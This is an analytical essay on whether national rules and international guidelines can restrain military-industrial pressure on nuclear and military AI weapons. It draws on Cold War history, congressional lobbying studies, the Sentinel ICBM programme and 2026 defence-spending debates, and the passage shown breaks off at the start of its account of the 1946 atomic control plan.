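# Whether national regulation and international guidelines can restrain military-industrial pressures on nuclear and AI technologies

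## The argument that military and industrial interests defeat rules on weapons

Arms control is the attempt by states to limit which weapons anyone may develop, how many a state may own, and how its forces may use them in war. Popes tried to restrict the crossbow, the European powers tried to restrict poison gas, submarines and aerial bombing, and the United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit nuclear missiles. Diplomats are now trying to limit weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI). The defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that success is "the exception, rather than the rule".

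One old explanation for the failures looks past the diplomats to the people who make the weapons. The military-industrial complex is the usual name for them: the armed services, weapons laboratories, arms makers and legislators who share an interest in weapons programmes. Military-industrial pressure is the push to build or keep a weapon that comes from those who gain money, jobs, budget or standing from it. Restraint means that a state does not build, test or deploy a weapon, or that it caps or destroys one, when it would otherwise have gone ahead. The pessimistic argument holds that the pressure beats the restraint, and it runs roughly as follows:

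1. The technology has military value.
2. Some people and organisations gain from building it.
3. These builders have access to the officials who decide.
4. The rules against it are weaker than the builders, or arrive after them.
5. Therefore the technology becomes a weapon.

Premises 1 to 3 are true of almost any weapons programme, including ones that governments later cancelled, so they cannot establish the conclusion alone. The conclusion depends mainly on premise 4, which comes close to restating it unless someone can say in advance what makes a rule weak. The three men associated with the argument said more about who gains and who has access than about what makes a rule weak.

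### Eisenhower, York and Zuckerman

Dwight Eisenhower, the general who became US president in 1953, brought the phrase "military-industrial complex" into common use in a televised farewell address on 17 January 1961. According to the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he said the country had no armaments industry until the latest of its world wars, but now had a permanent one. He said three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and annual military spending exceeded the net income of all American corporations. He warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". An industry of that size has influence through every town that depends on it, whether or not its managers seek it.

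The speech is milder than its reputation. Eisenhower spoke of the "imperative need" for the new industry and did not name any weapon that it had forced on him. He said he was disappointed over disarmament but did not blame the complex for it. The National Archives also credit him with slowing the push for higher defence spending, which his military standing helped him do. The address therefore supports premises 2 and 3, but Eisenhower presented premise 4 only as something that might come true if citizens stopped paying attention.

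Eisenhower's farewell address also warned about research. He said that scientists had come to depend on federal contracts, and that public policy might in turn become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". Two scientists who had worked inside the system later took up this idea.

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, recruited Herbert York when he was twenty-one, as he recalls in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Herbert York, 1988*. He became the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, then the Pentagon's head of research, and published *Race to Oblivion* in 1970. In the passages collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York*, he describes weapons technology as having "a life of its own", which politicians and their policies hardly affect. After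 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, he watched the armed services compete to build missiles, running six programmes where he thought three would do.

*The Arms Race* (Robinson, 1981), a pair of lectures by the economist Joan Robinson, quotes York at length on the motives of the arms race's promoters. York thought nearly all of them drew an income, profits or fees from it, but that their "psychic and spiritual needs" counted for much more. In his view, they took their self-esteem from a cause they believed to be essential, even holy, and some "made up problems to fit the solution" they had spent their careers on. If York is right, a government that wants to buy off the builders will find it harder than the budget figures suggest, because it can replace their contracts more easily than their sense of vocation.

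Solly Zuckerman, an anatomist by training, was central to Western defence planning as chief scientific adviser in London from 1960 to 1971, according to a news report of the time in Papers Past, a newspaper archive. He doubted that the pressure came from the generals. In Robinson's summary, he thought the military chiefs had become a channel through which the men in the laboratories passed on their own ideas. On this account, an engineer has the idea first and the military requirement follows. *Britain and the bomb* (Zuckerman, 1981) repeats his remark from twenty years earlier that "no military genius or experience went into the conception or design" of intercontinental missiles.

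Zuckerman also offered a reason why rules come slowly. Political leaders hold office briefly and inherit programmes from which hundreds of thousands of voters already earn their living. An American president must win over the Senate, whose members hear from military chiefs, industry and constituents. A British prime minister with a majority is freer. In 1960 Harold Macmillan committed himself to a complete ban on nuclear tests without asking his chiefs of staff or the heads of his laboratories. Premise 3 is therefore stronger under some constitutions than others. Zuckerman's remedy was that "the politicians will have to take charge of the technical men".

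Some evidence, including Zuckerman's own, counts against his argument. Milton Leitenberg, who studied military research for a United Nations report in the 1980s, found "extremely little, if any, 'technological imperative'" in decisions to develop and buy weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2010), which published the studies. Zuckerman himself reported that every presidential science adviser he had discussed the matter with saw no technical sense in more nuclear systems once each side could deter the other. York thought much the same. The technical experts were therefore divided, and those in the highest offices lost to those lower down. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) now calls on a new generation of researchers to take the advisers' side.

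Governments own and closely guard nuclear weapons, while private firms develop most AI, which has both civilian and military uses. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the US military once developed technologies that civilians then adapted, but now relies far more on civilian inventions. Companies therefore have much more influence over AI safety than they had over nuclear arms control, and a government may fear losing a military lead if it regulates them strictly. McNamara adds that AI is still outpacing regulators. These points support the argument that military and industrial interests defeat rules on weapons, but that argument often conflates a government's fear of losing its lead with a company's wish for profit.

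### Interest and fear

States also arm because they fear each other. *Arms Race and Disarmament*, an encyclopedia article, describes what political scientists call the security dilemma. When one state strengthens its forces to be safer, its rivals feel less safe and do the same, which makes the first state less safe again. Each can sincerely regard its own weapons as defensive. Two governments could therefore end up in an arms race even if all their officials were selfless and nobody profited from weapons.

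Robert McNamara, US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, described both causes in remarks that Arms Control Wonk (2014) reprints. He saw a "mad momentum" in nuclear weaponry, where people press from many directions for far more of a system than prudence requires once it works well. He also saw an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which any build-up by one side, or even the potential for one, leads the other to respond.

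The two causes need different remedies. If states build weapons out of fear, they need limits that apply to both sides and a way to check that the other side keeps them. If they build weapons because the builders want the work, they need domestic changes to who advises the government, who draws up the budget and what other work the builders could do. Neither remedy addresses the other cause. Inspecting missile sites in Siberia, for example, would not change the interests of a US senator whose voters assemble missiles.

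Some people draw a stronger conclusion from the security dilemma, that if the United States alone held back, other nuclear powers would too. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, disputes this (NIPP, 2021). Other critics of action-reaction models deny that arms races are fundamentally misunderstandings. A rival may simply want to be ahead. Reassurance won't restrain such a rival, though a limit that both sides can verify may still be worth having.

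It is difficult to tell interest from fear in a real decision. York's six missile programmes are an unusually clear case. Fear of Soviet rockets could explain three of them, and by his own estimate of need, only rivalry at home explains the rest. The atomic bomb is a less clear case. The Allies began it because they believed that Germany was building one, and they continued after it became clear in 1944 that the Germans had given up. But they were still fighting Japan, and a government at war hardly needs a lobby to persuade it to finish a powerful weapon. Robinson's clearest case of the momentum of research was the bombing of Nagasaki. She asked what the second attack was for, since a uranium bomb had already destroyed Hiroshima and a desert test had shown that the plutonium design worked. Yet she thought rivalry with the Soviet Union also played a part, because by her account Soviet forces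 were due to invade Manchuria the next day.

Weapons builders can also create fear. Before the 1960 presidential election, Americans heard that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than the United States. This "missile gap" did not exist, but Zuckerman listed it among the warnings that drove the arms race. York complained of a steady flow of "phony intelligence", which officials who knew better could not rebut without revealing secrets. So a minister may be sincerely afraid and still be acting in someone else's interest. Fear can also bring people into weapons work. York thought he had left it for good in 1945, but the first Soviet atomic test brought him back four years later.

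### A worked example

A game with invented numbers shows how the two causes combine. Two states each choose whether to restrain or to build. If both restrain, each gets 3. If both build, each gets 1, because they have spent money and are no safer. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore gets more by building, whether the other restrains (4 rather than 3) or builds (1 rather than 0). Without a rule, both build, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

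Now suppose that they agree to restrain, and that they have some means of verification, that is, of finding out whether a party keeps the rule: inspectors, satellites or seismometers. A state that cheats gets caught with probability *p*, and the other side then builds too. On average cheating pays

4(1 − *p*) + 1·*p* = 4 − 3*p*.

Keeping the rule gives a payoff of 3, which is more than the expected payoff from breaking it, 4 − 3*p*, whenever the probability of detection, *p*, exceeds 1/3. Verification can therefore be good enough even if it misses most violations.

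Now suppose the weapons builders privately gain *g* from the programme, in contracts or promotions, and have enough access to officials that the officials count this gain as if it belonged to the whole state. Cheating then looks worth 4 + *g* − 3*p* to the officials. The government can offer the builders compensation, meaning money or other programmes in return for accepting a limit. If the compensation is worth *c*, restraint looks worth 3 + *c*, and officials prefer it when *p* exceeds (1 + *g* − *c*)/3.

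| Private gain *g* | Compensation *c* | Cheating looks worth | Restraint looks worth | Restraint wins when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 − 3*p* | 3 | *p* > 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 − 3*p* | 3 | *p* > 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 − 3*p* | 3 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 5 − 3*p* | 4 | *p* > 1/3 |

A private gain of 1 doubles the detection rate needed for the rule to work. With a gain of 2, cheating and restraint are equally attractive even if detection is certain, so inspection alone cannot enforce it. Compensation of 1 exactly cancels a gain of 1. Weakening the builders' access to officials would also help. If officials gave the builders' gain only half weight, a gain of 2 would count as 1.

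The calculation for two sides with an agreement left out the payoff of 0 for a state left behind, because each side trusted the other not to cheat first. The calculation here removes that trust, along with the private gain and the compensation. The chance that the other side keeps the rule is *q*. A state that restrains itself gets 3 if the other side does the same. If the other side cheats, the state finds out with probability *p*, builds in response and gets 1; otherwise it gets 0. Restraint is then worth 3*q* + *p*(1 − *q*), and building is worth *q*(4 − 3*p*) + (1 − *q*). When *p* is 1/2, restraint is worth more only if *q* is above 1/2. When *p* is 9/10, *q* need only be above 1/18.

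Two states with no arms lobbyists may therefore both build weapons out of distrust, and good verification nearly solves that problem. Verification at the same 9/10 level would not restrain a state whose builders stand to gain 2. The example overstates the value of verification in one respect, because it assumes that the other side always learns of cheating early enough to catch up.

### Kinds of rule

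Premise 4 does not distinguish between kinds of rules. Treaties and laws are binding, which means they create legal duties. A treaty binds the states that join it. A domestic law binds the people and firms of one country, and courts can enforce it. A military directive, such as the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is an order from a defence ministry to its own forces, and the ministry can rewrite it. A guideline, such as a political declaration or a code that exporters follow, is an agreed standard of conduct without legal force.

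Lamberth and Scharre think that it makes little difference whether a rule is legally binding or only a guideline. States used poison gas in the First World War despite a treaty, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to limit missile exports, has had some success. They attribute compliance to reciprocity, meaning that a state holds back because it expects its rival to answer a violation in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. However, Morrow also found that domestic institutions in democracies make governments somewhat more likely to keep honouring a treaty that the enemy has broken.

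*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) attributes the weakness of international rules to the lack of an authority that can force states to comply, as a government can force people to comply within its own country. Domestic courts can enforce rules against a country's own army and firms, but a rival's army and firms remain free to build what the rules restrict.

### When arms control works

Lamberth and Scharre reduce the conditions for success to two: states must want the limit, and they must be able to carry it out.

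Whether states want arms control depends on how they weigh a weapon's perceived military value and "horribleness", which covers cruelty, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting a stable balance. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, yet chemical weapons are the ones most of the world has given up, because they are much less useful. The two conclude that arms control works most often on weapons that are not especially valuable.

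That finding is a problem for both sides of the debate. Optimists have to admit that many of the successes required states to give up little of military value. But if military value alone explains why states keep a weapon, the influence of weapons builders, which pessimists emphasize, adds nothing to the explanation. Lamberth and Scharre do not treat that influence as a separate factor. In their scheme, builders could matter only by persuading officials that a weapon is worth more than it is, which would raise its "perceived" value.

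Whether states can carry out a limit depends on several practical conditions. The limit has to be clear. Before 1914 states had outlawed gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany technically complied when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. States must also be able to avoid breaking the rule by mistake. Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities early in the Second World War, until German aircraft strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Agreement is easier with fewer parties, and the Cold War treaties often needed only two. Finally, each side must be able to check on the other. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, point out that whatever a state reveals to prove its compliance may also show an enemy where to strike.

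AI does poorly on most of these criteria. Many states and companies have it, it has no agreed definition, and a weapon that picks its own targets can look the same as one that does not. A state could also change the software after an inspection. Lamberth and Scharre therefore expect a ban on all military AI to fail, and see more hope for narrow limits on things that outsiders can observe, such as the size of an armed drone or the supply of advanced chips.

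Legal scholars have drawn up similar lists. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, names six criteria that separate weapons which have accepted regulation from weapons which have resisted it:

- effectiveness, or how well the weapon works;
- novelty;
- deployment, or how far armed forces already use it;
- medical compatibility, which concerns the wounds and whether doctors can treat them;
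- disruptiveness, or how much it upsets the existing order;
- notoriety, or how bad a name it has.

A year later, Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied the criteria to weapons that, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action. He found the evidence mixed, but on balance judged such weapons resistant to regulation, chiefly because nobody yet knew how effective they would be. He thought states were unlikely to accept a treaty specific to them soon. Lamberth and Scharre see an advantage in this uncertainty, since armed forces may give up a weapon more readily before they rely on it.

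*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cites Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar, along with Watts and Scharre, for its list of conditions, the first of which is a clear definition of what a rule covers. It also says that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can get the technology and when one defection gives the others a reason to defect.

Between the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy and the 2026 disputes over military AI, governments have tried every kind of rule described above. Four questions apply to each attempt:

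1. What did the rule demand, and of whom?
2. Who stood to gain from building anyway?
3. What did states then build, or not build?
4. Does military-industrial pressure explain the result, or does something else, such as fear of a rival, a weapon's low military value or the lack of any way to check? Pressure is the likelier answer where builders got more than the threat called for, or where a programme outlived the threat that had justified it.

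## How far arms makers and armed services drive weapons decisions

If military-industrial pressure drives weapons decisions, one would expect governments to place contracts when arms makers need work, whatever the enemy is doing. In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, the American political scientist James Kurth (1984) described a similar pattern, which he called the "follow-on imperative". When a major production line is about to run out of work, it gets a new contract, usually for a weapon much like the last one. Lockheed, for example, built the Polaris submarine missile, then Poseidon, then Trident. Under a related "bail-out imperative", the government finds work for a weapons maker in financial trouble.

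People can sincerely want the next weapons contract without being corrupt. If a production line closes, its engineers take other jobs, and the government may struggle to reassemble them in a crisis. The armed service loses a supplier it knows, and the local member of Congress loses jobs in the district.

Kurth compared this economic explanation with three others. The strategic explanation is that a government buys weapons in reaction to an enemy. The bureaucratic one is that armed services compete for budgets and missions, as York saw them do after Sputnik. The democratic one is that elected leaders, above all the president, choose what they think voters will reward. Kurth tested all four against the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. The follow-on imperative fitted many of them, but it did not easily explain the decision to put several warheads on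 one missile and aim each at a separate target. Strategy and bureaucratic rivalry seemed more plausible explanations for that decision. He concluded that no single theory was enough to explain the decisions he studied.

The follow-on imperative is also hard to refute. Few firms can build a bomber or a long-range missile, and most of them have a contract coming to an end, so almost any new award can be described as a follow-on. A firm that made the last two submarine missiles might win the third in a fair competition.

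The B-1 bomber is a better test because the builder stayed the same while the president changed. Jimmy Carter cancelled production in 1977 and Ronald Reagan revived it in 1981, though Rockwell, the builder, wanted the work both times. The bomber's supporters could not stop Carter from cancelling production, but flight tests continued, which made it easier for Reagan to revive it. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had also increased fear in the meantime.

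### Donations, jobs and votes in Congress

Congress controls defence spending, so researchers have looked for military-industrial pressure in its recorded votes. In *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, Bartels (1991) examined the House of Representatives in 1981, at the start of Reagan's military build-up. He used three votes on the fiscal 1982 defence budget to estimate how large a budget each of 108 members wanted. He related those preferences to the members' parties and districts using a probit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes.

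| Difference between two members | Difference in the budget they want | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Voters one point more in favour of defence spending, on a seven-point scale | +$12.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| $1,000 more Pentagon spending per resident | +$7.7 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Republican instead of Democrat | +$3.9 billion | $1.8 billion |
| $1,000 more federal tax per resident | −$4.1 billion | $3.7 billion |

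The first three estimates are each a little over twice their standard error, roughly the usual threshold for telling an effect from chance, so Pentagon money seems to have mattered. But the whole appropriation came to a little under $900 per American, which makes a $1,000 gap between two places very wide.

Voters' opinions probably mattered more. Bartels estimated that public demand for a build-up added almost $17 billion to the budget, about 10%. Iranian militants had seized the US embassy in Tehran, Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, and voters in 107 of the 108 districts leaned towards higher spending. Fear seems to have moved voters more than economic interest did, though the study cannot fully separate the two. People who live off defence contracts may favour defence spending for that reason, and Bartels accepted that local economic interests also worked through opinion. His figures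 for Pentagon money covered whole states, and he measured opinion from an average of 19 people per district.

Carlos Seiglie and Jun Xiang found a different pattern in House votes from 2011 to 2013, according to Peace Science Digest's *Why Do U.S. Congress Members Vote for Military Spending?* Party was the best predictor of how members voted. Of the 120 who opposed the annual defence policy bill, 104 were Democrats. The make-up of the district, such as its share of veterans, was the next best predictor. Donations from defence interests made a member more likely to support spending, but mattered less than party or district make-up. Neither public opinion nor having a military base or arms plant in the district seemed to make a difference.

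Rebecca Thorpe, in *The American Warfare State*, accepts that most quantitative studies find no systematic effect of local defence spending, but thinks they measure the wrong thing, because a missile plant matters more in a rural county with few other employers than in a large city. She mapped contractors and subcontractors across congressional districts and found that members whose districts depend on the industry press for defence spending whatever their views on security. One of the votes she used was a 1995 attempt to cut a defence bill by 3%, which she records as failing by 296 to 124. It is still uncertain whether dependence on the industry causes members' support, because contractors decide where to place subcontracts and may favour districts whose members already help them.

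Thorpe also writes that Congress failed to end a single weapons production line after the Soviet Union fell, although defence secretaries and military chiefs testified that many of the programmes were no longer needed. Fear cannot easily explain why Congress kept those lines open. US military spending still fell by about a third in real terms between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, so arms makers were more successful at keeping production lines open than at preventing budget cuts.

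Campaign donations raise the same problem of cause and effect. Public Citizen (2022), a consumer advocacy group, counted $10.2 million in defence-sector donations to members of the two armed services committees before they voted to raise the budget. The donors may have bought votes or rewarded members who would have voted that way anyway. Tripathi (2000), in *PAC Contributions and Defense Contracting*, studied contractors' donations to the House from 1980 to 1994 and found that larger defence budgets were a main cause of larger donations.

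The timing of donations can help show whether industry pressure drove a weapons decision. The Pentagon said it had enough Abrams tanks and wanted to save $3 billion by halting work on them. The Center for Public Integrity's *How the defense industry dodges budget cuts* reports that donations from the tank's maker, General Dynamics, rose from an average of $7,000 a week to nearly $50,000 around key hearings and votes. Congress kept paying for tanks. The army itself had judged that the threat did not justify the purchase, so pressure is the more likely explanation.

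The study with the cleanest design, Ağca and Igan (2015), compared firms before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which sharply raised defence spending for reasons unrelated to lobbying. Contracts nearly doubled in size for firms with political connections and grew by less than 10% for the others. There was no similar effect at other federal agencies, and firms that lobbied did not seem to be better at the work. According to a summary of the research at ProMarket, smaller and worse-performing firms gained more from lobbying. These results concern which firms received the money, while total spending rose because of the attacks and the war in Afghanistan.

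### The missile gap

The supposed missile gap began after Sputnik, when US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the early 1960s. The armed services had much the same evidence but came to disagree about the number. Air Force intelligence, whose service would run the American ICBMs, gave the highest estimates, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest.

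Satellite photographs settled the argument in September 1961, when an intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers. Later evidence lowered the figure to four. The United States already had several dozen ICBMs, as well as missiles in submarines, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman and 54 Titan II missiles by 1967.

Fear of a Soviet lead can explain the rush up to 1960, since nobody outside the Soviet Union could count its missiles. It explains the size of the force that followed less well. Planners could reply that the Soviet Union would build more later. It did, passing the American total around 1970, though the American build-up may have been one of its reasons. The Air Force asked for more Minuteman missiles, but McNamara held the number at 1,000. Pressure from arms makers and the armed services probably raised the total, but a determined defence secretary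 could still cap it.

### The Sentinel missile

The Air Force is now replacing the last of those Minutemen with a new ICBM, the Sentinel. In its strict form, the follow-on imperative would give the work to Boeing, which made the Minuteman. But Boeing dropped out of the competition and left Northrop Grumman as the only bidder, as the Heritage Foundation's *Boeing's Dropping Bid for Next-Generation ICBM Represents Shrinking Industrial Base* complained. The Air Force still got a successor missile for its bases and mission, though from a different manufacturer.

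The programme soon ran into a national rule meant to stop runaway spending. The Nunn-McCurdy Act applies when a weapon's unit cost rises 15% above its baseline, and treats a rise of 25% as critical, according to Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*. After a critical breach, the Pentagon must cancel the programme unless it certifies to Congress that:

- the weapon is essential to national security;
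- no cheaper alternative would do the job;
- the new cost estimate is reasonable;
- the weapon matters more than the programmes that will lose money to it;
- its managers can control the cost.

The Air Force reported a critical breach in the Sentinel program in January 2024. The Department of Defense certified the program anyway that July and put its cost at $140.9 billion. That is 81% above the 2020 estimate, which implies an original figure of about $78 billion. The warhead will cost another $15.9 billion.

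Nunn-McCurdy makes cancellation the default but leaves the decision to the department that wants the weapon. The review still led William LaPlante, the official in charge, to withdraw the programme's permission to enter full development, order a restructuring and accept a delay of several years.

Most of the extra cost came from the silos, the launch centres and the work of converting them. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos. It now plans to dig 450 new ones, up to 120 of them on land it would have to buy, according to Hadley (2026) in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*. Bad planning can explain the extra cost without any lobbying.

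In 2013 a government review that included the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the United States could cut its nuclear forces by up to a third and still deter attack. According to Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations, members of Congress from states with ICBM bases then helped defeat an amendment to reduce ICBMs from 450 to 300. In 2024 both armed services committees proposed barring the Pentagon from deploying fewer than 400 ICBMs. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Prohibit the Reduction of ICBMs* (2024) urged them to keep the ban in the final bill.

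Senators from North Dakota, Montana, Wyoming and Utah work together across party lines as the Senate ICBM Coalition. *Senate Coalition Highlights Value of America's Nuclear Missiles* (2016), from the Office of Senator John Hoeven, lists eight members, two from each state. The first three states have missile bases, and Utah has much of the work on the Sentinel missile. The coalition also published a paper before the Senate considered New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces.

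In *Inside the ICBM Lobby*, the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of the Sentinel missile programme, counts $87 million in donations to members of Congress from Northrop and its ten largest subcontractors over four election cycles. The firms spent another $226 million on lobbying. These totals overstate the effort behind the Sentinel because the firms also sell many other products besides missiles. The Quincy Institute also acknowledges that cancelling the Sentinel alone would not eliminate jobs at the bases, because those jobs depend on having ICBMs of some kind.

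Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, also made a strategic case for the missile, testifying that ICBMs protect the country if an enemy learns to find its submarines and catches its bombers on the ground. The physicist David Wright, quoted by the Quincy Institute, sees no technical reason left to keep ICBMs, because submarine missiles are now as accurate and the navy can communicate securely with its submarines. Congress may sincerely agree with Kendall. But it set a legal minimum after the military chiefs had accepted lower numbers, which suggests local interest, particularly since the senators defending the minimum represent states with the bases.

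The restructured programme has kept its support. General Dale White, who oversees it, told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that a new cost estimate would be ready by the summer, according to *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer* (Salem, 2026). The hearing's chair, Deb Fischer, represents Nebraska, which also has Minuteman silos. In June, Hoeven was seeking more than $4.6 billion for the missile and faster silo construction in North Dakota, according to *Hoeven Reviews Minot Missions with Air Force Secretary* (Office of Senator John Hoeven, 2026). The new cost figures were still not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*.

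Wolfe (2026) reported on 5 December, in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*, that the Pentagon was close to approving full development of the Sentinel missile again. The U.S. Air Force plans a first launch from a test pad in 2027 and the first working missiles in the early 2030s, according to its *Delivering deterrence*.

Without the lobby, the United States would probably still be replacing the Minuteman in some form, because Russia and China are modernising their forces, but it might well be buying fewer missiles.

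### The Soviet defence ministries

The Soviet Union had no shareholders, campaign donations or contested elections. If private profit were the source of the pressure, Soviet weapons programmes should have been free of it.

Arms makers also influenced weapons decisions in the Soviet Union. A group of industrial ministries ran the arms factories and design bureaus, and a Military-Industrial Commission coordinated them. Dmitry Ustinov, who took charge of armaments production in 1941, became defence minister in 1976. In the late 1960s the missile designers Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei fought over who should build the next medium-sized ICBM. Leonid Brezhnev's government settled the dispute by building both designs, which Western governments called the SS-17 and the SS-19. York's complaint about duplicate American missiles would have applied equally to these.

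Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader before Brezhnev, tells a similar story in his memoirs, *Khrushchev Remembers* (1970). At Camp David in 1959, Eisenhower described how his military chiefs would ask for money for a new programme. He would refuse, they would say the Soviet Union was already funding one, and he would give in. Khrushchev replied that the same thing happened to him.

Budgets, careers and professional pride can therefore sustain the pressure without profit. The same state system also ran a secret germ-weapons programme after a treaty had banned them. Public ownership of arms makers would remove the shareholders but leave the other motives in place. Profit may still do harm in the United States, where firms can also pay for lobbyists and campaigns.

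### Money and lobbying around military AI

Congress is considering a defence budget for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion, and describes its annual discretionary spending as the largest in US history in real terms. The defence budget is 3.22% of the economy, well below the Cold War average. The committee attributes the increase to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also added almost $92 billion to the president's discretionary request, for areas that include munitions, drones and shipbuilding.

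Autonomous systems still make up a small share of the Pentagon's budget requests. For fiscal 2026, the first year it listed them separately, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for them, a little over 1% of its total. An emergency request after the 2026 war with Iran included $2.4 billion for drones and $21 billion for munitions, according to Senator John Hoeven's office. These figures exclude AI that the services buy as part of something else, such as software for choosing targets.

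Unlike the older arms makers, some of the companies competing for this money develop weapons with venture capital and then look for a buyer. One of them, Anduril, which makes drones and the software that runs them, raised $2.5 billion in June 2025 at a valuation of $30.5 billion. Kurth's contractor wants an order to keep a factory open, whereas a venture-funded firm wants orders to justify the price its investors have already paid. That may push it to promote a new kind of weapon before any armed service has asked for one.

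The new firms also donate to politicians. Military Times' *Defense contractors have donated millions to members of Congress, new report finds* (2026) names Anduril beside Lockheed Martin among the donors, but adds that the whole industry supplies only a small percentage of the money going to Congress. The donors choose their recipients carefully. NOTUS's *Defense Contractors Pump Big Money Into Congressional Campaign Accounts Amid Iran War* reports that Ken Calvert, who heads the House subcommittee that drafts the defence spending bill, received more than $200,000 from contractors' political committees and executives in the first three months of 2026.

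Established arms makers may also slow the adoption of new weapons. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that the US services and their main contractors are still attached to expensive crewed ships and aircraft, and have moved too slowly into AI-guided drones. In December 2025 the Pentagon planned to reach 300,000 drones by 2027, while Ukraine expected to make ten million in 2026. If he is right, rivalry with China and the lessons of recent wars are pushing the United States towards AI weapons, while part of the military-industrial complex is resisting. Makers of older weapons could then support a rule that limited AI weapons.

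The Pentagon has become a part-owner of some of its suppliers. It took a $400 million stake in a rare-earths producer in July 2025 and a $1 billion stake in L3Harris's rocket-motor business in April 2026, according to Washington Technology's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026). These investments may secure scarce supplies, but they also give the Pentagon a financial interest in its suppliers' success, which weakens it as a check on what weapons cost and whether they are needed.

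Senators have proposed limits on the Pentagon's equity stakes in firms in their version of the annual defence policy bill, which authorises $1.15 trillion. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026) reports that the bill would create a dedicated account for these stakes, starting with $250 million. The account could pay only for critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, so it could not fund another stake in rocket motors. The bill would also cap investments at $500 million, require a review of conflicts of interest and bar the Pentagon from holding board seats, according to Washington Technology.

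A rule in the same bill would affect contractors more directly. From June 2027, it would limit the Pentagon's ability to give procurement contracts to firms that buy back their own shares or pay dividends, according to Mayer Brown's *Senate NDAA Would Impose Sweeping New Restrictions on Stock Buybacks and Dividends* (2026). In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) asked for the rule's removal, arguing that it would drive commercial companies away from defence work. The Chamber also opposed giving the government broader rights to contractors' technical data and supported multi-year contracts.

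Most of these requests concern the terms of business, and would be worth making whichever weapons the Pentagon bought. But such terms can also affect who controls a weapon. SpaceX and other firms pitched missile defence as a subscription in which they would own the system and the Pentagon would pay to use it. A clause in a defence policy bill appears to reject the idea by reserving the work for federal employees and the armed forces, according to Tech Policy Press' *The good, bad and really weird AI provisions*.

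Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly in the November 2026 elections, while groups that favour AI safety did well, according to Transformer's "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026). Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. It also found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the industry's groups may have lost mainly because they backed the wrong candidates in a Democratic year. Their campaigns were about regulating AI in general, whereas AI companies' military contracts depend more on committees and procurement officials, whom few voters watch.

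## The failed plan for international control of atomic energy, 1945-1950

Scientists who were helping to build the atomic bomb were the first people to press for international rules on it. In June 1945, five weeks before the first test, seven of them at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent the War Department a secret memorandum, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They warned that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years, because foreign physicists already understood the basic facts and the Soviet Union was unlikely to lack uranium. They expected an arms race to start "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of the bomb, and thought other nations might overcome the American lead in three or four years. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.

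The seven thought that distrust was the only obstacle to an agreement, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make it worse. They proposed showing the bomb to the world first, in a desert or on a barren island. They also answered the argument that Congress and the public would want a return on the money already spent on the bomb, pointing out that Americans had paid for large stocks of poison gas and did not want their forces to use it. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), the report did not persuade Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, or his advisers. One adviser was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, where the bomb was designed.

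### How the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have worked

By early 1946 Oppenheimer was helping to write a plan for international control. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, headed the committee, and David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, led its five consultants. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) began by rejecting the obvious idea, a ban on bombs policed by inspectors.

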